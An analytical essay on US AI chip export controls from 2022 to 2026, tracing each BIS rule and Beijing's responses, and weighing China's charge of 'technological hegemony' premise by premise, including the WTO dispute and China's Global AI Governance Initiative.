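# China's charge that US AI chip export controls are technological hegemony

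## The US chip rules and what Beijing said about each

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Under these export controls, sellers need a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, and the government often refuses to grant one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls and has revised them several times since 2022. Washington says they protect national security, above all by keeping computing power away from China's armed forces. Beijing says security is a pretext. The day after the first rule came out, China's Foreign Ministry said the United States was acting to maintain its "technological hegemony", meaning a dominant position in technology that it uses to hold other countries back.

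Two ministries speak for Beijing on the chip rules. Foreign Ministry spokespeople take reporters' questions at daily briefings, and the ministry publishes transcripts. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which handles foreign trade measures and runs China's own export controls, mostly issues short written answers to a single question from an unnamed reporter. It also holds press conferences, where it repeats the same phrases. Most readers abroad read these statements in English versions by state media or news agencies. These versions differ in ways that matter for the word "hegemony".

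### October 2022: chips and chipmaking tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave the rule's purpose as limiting China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications". Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a computing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included the speed threshold because AI developers train large models on thousands of chips wired together. The bureau also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from supporting certain advanced chip factories in China without a licence. Reuters reported on Euronews that the controls also covered some chips that foreign factories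 made with American equipment.

BIS now calls the computing score total processing performance, or TPP. To work it out, take the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large AI models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4% over the threshold. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, at 624 trillion operations per second, but the bit length is half, so the score is the same. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers.

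Beijing first responded within a day, on 8 October, when the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls out of "the need to maintain its sci-tech hegemony" and to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies". These quotations follow the Associated Press's English wording in The Independent's *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips* (2022); Reuters translated "sci-tech hegemony" as "technological hegemony". Mao added that the controls would also hurt American companies, and that "weaponization and politicization" of science and trade would not stop China's progress.

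It is less certain that MOFCOM also used the word "hegemony". Its statement of 10 October covered both the chip rule and a change to the Unverified List, a US list of foreign firms with which exporters must take extra steps before doing business. MOFCOM welcomed the removal of nine Chinese entities from that list and objected to the addition of 31 others. *China strongly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Asia News Network, 2022) reproduced a *China Daily* version of the statement that called the American moves "an act of scientific and technological hegemony". *China Criticizes New US Export Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2022) used an unofficial translation that called them "a typical practice of technological bullying". The Chinese words for hegemony (*baquan*) and bullying (*baling*) share their first character, so a translator could easily confuse them. "Bullying" would also fit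 MOFCOM's later vocabulary better. Mao's use of "hegemony" is more certain because two news agencies independently translated the remark that way.

Mao took another question on the chip rule six days later. The transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022* (2022), shows that she opposed the "overstretching of the national security concept", Beijing's term for citing security to justify measures that it says serve commercial or political ends. She argued that supply chains are shaped by "the law of the market and the choices of businesses", and that political curbs on them weaken an already fragile world economy. She said China would work with other countries against "bullying practices in sci-tech", but did not use the word "hegemony".

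### October 2023: closing the A800 gap

Nvidia had kept selling under the 2022 rule by offering the A800. This chip computed as fast as the A100, so it also scored 4,992, but Nvidia cut the chip-to-chip speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both its computing and chip-to-chip speed thresholds, so the A800 needed no licence.

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the chip-to-chip test. Under the new rule, a chip needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance line or a new "performance density threshold" (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Density is the TPP score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density threshold stops makers from getting under the performance line by selling the same design as several smaller chips. The A800 has the same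 TPP score as the A100, so it now needed a licence.

Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half of 4,800. The rule also has a lower tier, for less dense chips, that starts at 2,400. Nvidia probably kept the H20's score 32 points below that on purpose.

The 2023 rule also covered more countries. It stopped Chinese companies from buying controlled chips through subsidiaries abroad. *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later extended to cover the new rules, lists licence requirements for more than 40 additional countries where BIS saw a heightened risk of resale to China. BIS also added 13 Chinese entities to the Entity List, the US list of organisations that nobody may send controlled goods to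 without a licence.

The stated reason was again military. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo pointed to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was concerned about the use of advanced AI in military decision-making, electronic warfare, signals intelligence and surveillance. Technological leadership was also part of the official reasoning, though not quite as Beijing's charge would suggest, because BIS raised it to explain why it had kept the controls narrow. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites a 2018 law under which national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science and manufacturing, and says that cutting American firms off from too much trade could undercut that leadership.

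MOFCOM replied on 18 October. According to *MOC slams new chip restrictions by US* (Wang, 2023), its spokesperson accused the United States of overstretching national security yet again, of misusing export controls and of "unilateral bullying". The ministry said that the chip industry is highly globalised, so the controls obstruct trade among companies in many countries, and that American chip firms had themselves suffered "huge losses". It asked Washington to lift the controls without delay and promised "all necessary measures" to protect China's rights and interests. CGTN's *China strongly opposes U.S. inclusion of Chinese firms on entity list* gives the phrase as "necessary measures", so not much should be inferred from the word "all".

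### December 2024: memory, tools and 140 companies

AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, to fetch data as fast as they process it. On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted exports of this memory to China, added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and put 140 companies on the Entity List, among them the Chinese toolmaker Naura. According to WorldECR's *China hits back as US adds 140 companies to Entity List* (2024), two of the new provisions extend US control to foreign-made chipmaking tools bound for China and to foreign-made items that derive from US technology and are bound for certain listed companies.

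American officials were more open this time about wanting to slow China's chip industry itself. Matthew Axelrod, then assistant secretary for export enforcement, said the listings aimed to stop Chinese companies from "leveraging U.S. technology to indigenously produce advanced semiconductors". *U.S. adds 140 firms to list of Chinese technology companies* (Kurtenbach, 2024) reports that he tied this to military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and repression. Security was still a reason, but the immediate target was China's capacity to make the chips at home, and a Chinese official would find this the easiest part of American policy to quote.

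On 2 December, before the rule came out, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian was asked about a Reuters report that it was coming. He accused the United States of "maliciously blocking and suppressing China" and promised "resolute measures" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 2, 2024*, 2024).

MOFCOM followed that night, calling the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and non-market behavior", as rendered in English in Global Times' *US talks one way and acts another* (2024). It also accused Washington of expanding its "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for US rules that bind companies and trade outside the United States. The ministry counted 136 listed Chinese entities, not 140. It appears to have counted only those listed under China, since Kurtenbach reports that a few of the 140 were Chinese-owned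 businesses in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

When an AFP reporter asked Lin on 3 December what measures China would take, he named none. He said China had "lodged serious protests", opposed "illegal unilateral sanctions" and long-arm jurisdiction, and would "do what is necessary" to protect its security and development interests. He also welcomed growing opposition to "small yards with high fences", a play on the Biden administration's description of its policy (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2024*, 2024). MOFCOM responded more concretely the same day by restricting exports of several minerals to the United States.

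### November 2026: renting chips abroad

The United States also loosened some controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider licences case by case for sales to China of chips scoring under 21,000 TPP, subject to conditions. This made Nvidia's H200 eligible for case-by-case review, although it scores more than three times the 2022 threshold.

Meanwhile, a Chinese company could use still more powerful chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. This was lawful because BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026). MOFCOM had issued a reply in June 2026 about "loopholes" in the US controls.

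BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026. Anyone sending such chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An amount is large if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), counting linked data centres as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. About 760 H100s, or roughly 95 eight-chip servers, therefore reach the threshold. Leading AI laboratories train on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule covers rentals far smaller than a frontier training run.

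Data centres already selling this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media.

The second main provision requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher risk that they will be diverted to China. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also warns governments that Washington will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system.

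BIS justified these controls by saying that Chinese users could use AI models trained or run on such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy and attack through computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. It described the remote-access control as "a logical extension of existing controls". That description fits the control's purpose, since renting a chip can serve a user as well as buying one. Legally, however, the control is more of a break from earlier policy, given the advice of 2009 and 2014.

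Both ministries answered on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and said that China would take "necessary steps". MOFCOM, which used neither label, accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and of departing from the consensus the two presidents had reached. It asked Washington to return to consultation and warned, "Should the US side insist on going its own way, China will take countermeasures", as translated in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

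### How the wording changed

| Date | Ministry | Its label for the US measure | What it said China would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2022 | Foreign Ministry | "sci-tech hegemony" | no step reported |
| 10 Oct 2022 | MOFCOM | "hegemony" or "bullying", depending on the translation | no step reported |
| 14 Oct 2022 | Foreign Ministry | "bullying practices in sci-tech" | oppose them together with other countries |
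| 18 Oct 2023 | MOFCOM | "unilateral bullying" | "all necessary measures" |
| 2 Dec 2024 | MOFCOM | "economic coercion", "long-arm jurisdiction" | "necessary measures" |
| 3 Dec 2024 | Foreign Ministry | "illegal unilateral sanctions", "long-arm jurisdiction" | "do what is necessary" |
| 17 Nov 2026 | Foreign Ministry | "economic coercion", "long-arm jurisdiction" | "necessary steps" |
| 17 Nov 2026 | MOFCOM | abuse of export controls | "countermeasures", if Washington persists |

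The Foreign Ministry used the word "hegemony" on 8 October 2022, and MOFCOM may have used it two days later. Neither used it in the later replies in the table. The Foreign Ministry had not given up the idea, since it published a paper called "US Hegemony and Its Perils" in February 2023.

Those other words mostly come from trade disputes. MOFCOM said in all four years that the American measures undermine market rules, damage the international economic and trade order, and threaten the stability of supply chains. "Overstretching" national security is also a legal accusation. World trade rules allow a government to restrict trade for its essential security interests, and Beijing is accusing Washington of stretching that exception too far. In China Daily's *China opposes US' inclusion of 36 firms on entry list* (2022), MOFCOM says that export controls should be "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory",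 and non-discrimination is a founding principle of the World Trade Organization. China had filed a complaint there against the chip controls in December 2022, the same month. A trade panel can examine a charge of discrimination, but a charge of hegemony would be of little use in such a case because it concerns motive.

Washington and its allies had already been accusing Beijing of "economic coercion" and "non-market" practices. In 2023, the G7 governments issued a statement against economic coercion that observers widely read as aimed at China. MOFCOM seems to have been returning the accusations in the same terms.

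The change in the last column is harder to weigh. "Necessary measures" could mean any step, while "countermeasures" means one directed at the other side. The Chinese text, in 每经网's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), uses *fanzhi cuoshi*, the term that China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law uses for asset freezes, visa refusals and bans on doing business, though MOFCOM did not cite that law. But the 2026 threat was conditional and came with an invitation to talk, days before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. The vaguer phrase also doesn't show how hard Beijing will act. In December 2024 MOFCOM promised only "necessary measures", and the mineral restrictions followed within a day.

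## Is it hegemony or national security? The argument premise by premise

The Foreign Ministry explained what it means by technological hegemony in February 2023, four months after Mao Ning used the phrase about the first chip rule. In part four of its paper, reprinted in China Daily's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), the ministry accuses the United States of using monopoly power, suppression and technology restrictions to "deter other countries' scientific, technological and economic development". The Chinese word, *baquan*, is harsher than "hegemony", which Western scholars of international relations often use neutrally for the predominance of one state. *Baquan* implies that the strong state abuses its strength. In the bilingual text of Kekenet's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), the Chinese title lists *baquan* with *badao* (high-handedness) and *baling* (bullying).

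Technological hegemony in this sense requires a dominant position, the use of that position against other countries, and the aim of holding them back. Neither a lead nor a monopoly is enough. A country can lead simply because its firms make better chips, and it can sell them to anyone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the Netherlands is not generally called a hegemon. The closest concept is containment, which means limiting a rival's growth, but a state can attempt it without being dominant and for purely defensive reasons. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), by the American law firm Covington, describes the October 2022 rules as a new approach to "technology containment". Beijing's term "hegemony" adds the claim that Washington's motive is to protect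 its own primacy.

The ministry cites Japan as a precedent. It says the United States investigated Japan's chip industry in the 1980s under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. By its account, Washington then imposed tariffs and forced Japan to sign a semiconductor agreement, and Japan's market share fell from 50% to 10%. In fact, Japan signed the agreement first, in 1986, and Ronald Reagan imposed the tariffs in 1987, complaining that Japan was not keeping it. The fall in market share also took about three decades, during which South Korean firms took over much of the memory business and Taiwanese factories began making chips that other companies designed.

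The Japanese case still helps Beijing. Japan was an ally and no military threat, yet Washington acted against a chip industry that was beating its own. Security was part of the argument then too, because American officials worried that their weapons would come to depend on Japanese chips. But the United States was trying to stop Japan from selling chips too cheaply, while today's controls stop China from buying them. A closer modern parallel is the Section 301 finding of December 2025 that China targets the chip industry "for dominance". The finding led to a new tariff on Chinese chips that starts at 0% and rises in June 2027, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026).

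No Chinese spokesperson has set out the whole charge as one argument, but four years of statements add up to this:

1. The United States controls points in the chip supply chain that others cannot replace.
2. It uses that control to keep its technological lead.
3. It stretches national security to cover restrictions that security does not require.
4. The controls break trade rules.
5. The controls will backfire.

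China concludes that the controls are hegemony and not self-defence. Only the claims about control, motive and security bear directly on that conclusion. The controls would be unlawful if they broke trade rules and unwise if they backfired, but a lawful, successful policy could still be hegemonic.

### Who controls the supply chain

Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes American strengths and weaknesses in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* (2023), an article on American pressure on China's chip industry. American companies had 47% of the world chip market in 2020, compared with 19% for South Korean companies and 5% for mainland Chinese ones. They dominate chip design, the core patents and key parts of chipmaking machines. The United States is weak in manufacturing, and Zhao cites American government estimates that it imports 90% of its advanced chips from Taiwan.

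American power over chips is therefore mostly power to block. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whom Zhao cites, use the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's ability to cut others off from a global network when it controls a hub. Companies in allied countries control part of the chip hub. ASML is Dutch and several other leading toolmakers are Japanese, so Washington had to negotiate with both governments in early 2023. When a reporter asked about that deal, Mao Ning said that American long-arm jurisdiction rests on "national power and financial hegemony" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2023*, 2023).

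Three years later, Congress was still trying to bring allies' export controls into line with US ones. A House committee passed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act on 22 April 2026, and China's Ministry of Commerce objected in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee's Passage*. The United States would have little need for such a law if it controlled the chipmaking machines by itself. So the premise holds for a US-led coalition, and only as long as China cannot build substitutes.

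### Keeping the lead, or keeping chips from the army

The best evidence for Beijing's account of the motive comes from Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser. Three weeks before the first chip rule, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) dropped the long-standing "sliding scale" policy of trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also called export controls a potential "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries, and pointed to Russia, which he said had resorted to using dishwasher chips in military equipment.

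Later US strategy documents expressed similar aims. Biden's National Security Strategy, published within a month of that remark and five days after the chip rule, included the aim of "maintaining an enduring competitive edge over the PRC." When a reporter quoted this to Mao Ning, she called such thinking a "Cold War zero-sum mentality" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022* (2022)). Donald Trump put it more bluntly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative.

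The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, gives different reasons for them. It said in 2022 that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and decisions, improve autonomous weapons and commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, said China was using these technologies to "monitor, track, and surveil" its own citizens. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports* (2023), the committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, similarly said the chips could "supercharge weapons and state surveillance".

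American law joins the aims of technological leadership and national security. The 2018 statute that the bureau cited on technological leadership, now in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, also lists military purposes such as preserving "the qualitative military superiority of the United States". Officials may use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" it sets out, so they may not treat technological leadership as irrelevant.

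The chips make it even harder to separate military from civilian use. The same processor can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks targets from satellite images, so a limit on a chip's TPP score restricts both. Sullivan has argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so civilian breakthroughs go straight to its security agencies. If he is right, keeping chips from a Chinese internet company is a military measure. But the same argument would justify restricting almost anything that makes China's economy more capable.

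Commercial and security motives would lead to different rules, which is one way to tell them apart. If Washington cared only about commercial primacy, it would also try to hold back European and South Korean competitors, but it mostly lets them buy the chips. It also would not have exempted shopping and social media recommendation systems from the 2026 limits on remote access. But if it cared only about weapons, it would have less reason to stop China from making its own advanced chips for any purpose, which was the stated target of the 2024 listings. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, a trade economist whom Zhao quotes, suspects that the 2022 rule was also meant to take business from European toolmakers.

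Beijing is therefore right that one aim of the controls is to keep the US lead, but wrong to treat this as proof that they have no military aim.

### How small the yard stayed

The Biden administration answered the charge of overreach with a policy it called "small yard, high fence", which meant strict controls on a few technologies. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan used the phrase in an April 2023 speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan 2023). He said the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" and a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily. He denied that they were a "technology blockade" and noted that trade with China had just set a record.

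William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), had already doubted this. In his CSIS column on the September 2022 speech, *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he wrote that Sullivan was abandoning the established policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items". He feared a return to Cold War controls that would hurt American companies most. Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, by contrast wanted broader restrictions. He argued in a collection of responses published by Brookings that limiting military technology was not enough and that the two economies should decouple.

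Chinese officials have mostly attacked the "high fence" part of the US "small yard and high fence" policy, arguing that restrictions will not hold China back. A week after the Brookings speech, Mao Ning said that American pressure would only strengthen China's resolve to become self-reliant (Global Times, *US suppression of China only strengthens nation's resolve to become self-reliant*, 2023). In February 2024, when a reporter told her that Nvidia had named Huawei as a competitor in AI chips, she replied that "small yard and high fence" would "not stop China's innovation-driven development" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 27, 2024*, 2024). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in March 2025 that the policy "cannot suppress the spirit of innovation" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Member of the Political Bureau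 of the CPC Central Committee*, 2025).

These are predictions that the policy will fail. The other phrase, "overstretching" security, is the complaint about the size of the yard. Ma (2025) reported that Lin Jian used it against the Trump administration in February 2025. MOFCOM was still making the point in June 2026, when it accused Washington of abusing export controls "in the name of national security" (Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026)).

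The controls did expand, from top-end chips and chipmaking tools for China to weaker chips, memory, more tools and dozens of other countries. The broadest version was the AI Diffusion rule, which the departing Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could have bought chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could have expected refusal. Everyone else, including India, Switzerland and Poland, would have received a national allowance through 2027 of about 790 million TPP (total processing performance), equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, with some exceptions and room to negotiate. The rule would also have controlled the weights (learned numbers) of the most powerful closed AI models.

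A worldwide licensing system is hard to describe as a small yard or to reconcile with Sullivan's "small number of countries". Its defenders said that chips sold to third countries could reach China through smuggling or rental, so controls on China alone would not be enough. But the rule would also have let Washington decide how much AI computing power most of the world could buy, which is close to what Beijing means by hegemony.

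The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation and demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. The same day, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them, but it soon softened the wording. The licence requirements of November 2026 for five countries revived the worry about diversion, but on a much smaller scale.

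Whether the United States overstretched depends on what the restricted goods are compared with. They are still a small part of all US-China trade, but they are most of what matters for the computing power a country needs to build advanced AI. The American chip industry has also called the controls "overly broad", in a statement quoted in *China flays new US curbs on chip exports* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2023), though it has an obvious interest in selling more. Beijing has a good case that "small yard" stopped being an accurate description, but a weaker one that the added controls had nothing to do with security, since many of them closed loopholes in earlier ones.

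### The case at the World Trade Organization

China filed its WTO complaint, case DS615, on 12 December 2022. Its basic claim is straightforward, because world trade rules generally forbid members to restrict exports through licences or to treat one member's trade worse than another's, and the chip rules do both. The key issue is the security exception, which covers action that a government "considers necessary". The United States agreed to consultations, the first stage of a case, but maintained that national security is not for the WTO to judge.

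WTO panels have rejected that position. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine decided that it could check whether the circumstances named in the exception existed, though it gave governments wide latitude to decide what was necessary. On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed, another panel ruled that American steel and aluminium tariffs did not qualify because there was no war or comparable emergency in international relations.

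The United States would have a better argument on chips than it had on steel, because the exception also covers trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and the US chip rules name military uses. Since the chips have both civilian and military uses, a panel would have to decide whether selling them to a Chinese internet company indirectly supplies the army.

A WTO panel seems unlikely to decide the dispute, because China appears never to have requested one after consultations. The United States refused to let Russia join those consultations, citing the invasion of Ukraine (Taipei Times, 2023). Even a Chinese victory might change nothing, because a losing government can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 the United States blocked,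 for the 95th time, a proposal to fill the body's seats. The United States also appealed to the body over tax credits that a panel had ruled against.

The claim that the controls break trade rules is therefore plausible but unproved. The United States helped disable the appeals system, which gives some support to China's broader complaint that the strongest country exempts itself from rules it helped to write.

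### Whether the controls backfired

In November 2022 the Foreign Ministry's Zhao Lijian predicted that the chip restrictions would "eventually backfire" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on November 10, 2022* (2022)). By 2025 Wang Yi was speaking as if they had. Asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose R1 model had come close to OpenAI's best that January, he said that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". The controls could backfire by hurting American companies or by speeding up China's progress, and the evidence for these two effects differs.

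American companies lost business. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that export controls on Chinese customers had cut about $130 billion from the market value of their American suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Yet Nvidia's total revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion between its 2023 and 2025 financial years, as demand elsewhere soared. Nvidia, the most exposed company, has not been left short of money for research, which Reinsch feared would happen to American firms that lost exports.

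DeepSeek is weaker evidence than Wang suggested. It trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. These chips, like the A800, had slower chip-to-chip links and were legal under the 2022 rule. The limits probably did encourage ingenuity, since DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code to make the most of those links. But Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, argued that the model did not show the controls had failed, because they take years to have their full effect and mainly limit the total number of chips a country can use.

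Chinese developers report the same constraint. In December 2025 DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. A month later Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years. He also said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power.

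Domestic chips had not filled the gap by then. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that month that the company's best chip was still a generation behind American ones, though Huawei could compensate by linking many together. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. In November 2026, Chinese companies were still renting enough American chips abroad that Washington wrote a rule about the practice.

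None of this shows what would have happened without the controls. China was already spending heavily on chips, and Zhao cites an American estimate of $150 billion since 2014. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers domestic customers with few alternatives, which subsidies could not easily buy, so they may help China's industry in the long run. So far, the controls seem to have held back China's computing capacity more than its models. MOFCOM has repeatedly asked Washington to lift them, which also suggests that Beijing does not think they help China.

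### Whether the conclusion follows

Beijing's argument assumes that a measure serves either hegemony or security. American officials reject that choice because they believe their country's technological lead keeps it safe. That makes the security reason sincere, but it doesn't answer the charge of hegemony, because a country that must stay ahead to be safe always has a reason to hold others back.

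A limit on the lead the United States seeks would help to distinguish defence from hegemony. Under the old sliding scale, once the United States was two generations ahead, it could let China have the rest. The goals of "as large of a lead as possible" and "unchallenged" dominance set no such limit. Judged by those two statements, American policy fits the Foreign Ministry's definition of hegemony, even if every military fear behind it is well founded.

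American practice fits the charge less well. A government set on the largest possible lead would not have withdrawn the AI Diffusion rule without an equally broad replacement, or agreed to consider H200 sales to China. Even if the controls were hegemonic, it doesn't follow that they would be unjustified. That depends on how dangerous advanced AI would be in the hands of China's armed forces, and on whether narrower controls could keep it from them. Beijing hardly discusses either question in its statements on the chip rules.

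## Monopoly and the equal right to develop AI

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a statement of principles from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, discusses the dangers of AI in more general terms. Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Washington had issued its second chip rule the day before, but the timing was probably a coincidence, since governments prepare such texts months ahead. One of the initiative's eleven proposals bears directly on chip controls.

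### The paragraph on equality

China's proposal begins by calling for "equal rights to develop and use AI" for every country, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". "Social system" is Beijing's usual term for the difference between communist and capitalist states, so under the proposal a country could not be denied AI for having one-party rule. The right covers developing AI as well as using it, so a country that could rent an American chatbot but couldn't buy the chips to train its own would have only half of it. China then calls on countries to share AI knowledge and to release AI technologies under open-source terms, which let anyone copy and modify them.

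China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. A group falls under this clause only if that is its aim. The G7 is an exclusive group, but its governments, then drafting a code of conduct for AI developers, were not necessarily obstructing anyone. The US deal with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking tools fits the clause much better.

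Finally, China opposes the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to put up barriers or disrupt the world's supply chain for AI. It objects to using a monopoly against others, but not to having one. ASML could remain the only maker of its machines as long as the Dutch government let it sell them to China. "Unilateral coercive measures" is the United Nations term for sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council's approval, and the General Assembly regularly condemns them over American objections. The Chinese version puts the word *eyi*, "maliciously", before both "obstruct" and "disrupt", and Mao Ning had used the same word about the first chip rule. The official English version leaves it out, which makes the English prohibition broader.

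The initiative does not name any country or mention chips, but state media linked it to the US chip controls the same day. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contrasted it with American "restrictions and blockade aimed at preserving its hegemony", and also reported the new chip rule and MOFCOM's reply. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson quoted in the same article spoke only of "a constructive approach" to universal concerns. Governments could therefore welcome the initiative without taking sides against Washington.

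### Three rights in one

The initiative does not distinguish among a right not to be obstructed, a right to be supplied and a right to a say in the rules. Each right would require something different of a country that exports chips.

A right not to be obstructed would only oblige the exporting country to drop licence requirements that single out particular countries. Nvidia could still charge what it liked, serve its largest customers first or turn a buyer away.

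A right to be supplied is far more demanding. China comes closest to claiming one when it calls for open-source release and for assistance to developing countries. To satisfy it, the exporter might have to subsidise chips or give away computing time. The difference matters because price would have limited the poorest countries more than the American allowance under the abandoned AI Diffusion rule. The standard national allowance was about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, which at roughly $25,000 each would have cost $1.25 billion, before any spending on buildings or electricity. Open-source licences would help these countries get software and models, but not the factories needed to make chips.

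The right to a say rests on the last of the eleven proposals, in which China asks for more "representation and voice" for developing countries and for "equal rules". Ma Jihua, a Beijing industry analyst, told Global Times that countries lagging behind in AI should help to set the rules "instead of being spectators". Under such a right, an exporting country would have to consult the countries its controls affect or leave the decision to an international body. This right is distinct from access to chips, since that body might still vote to restrict them, and Washington could lift all its controls without giving any other country a say.

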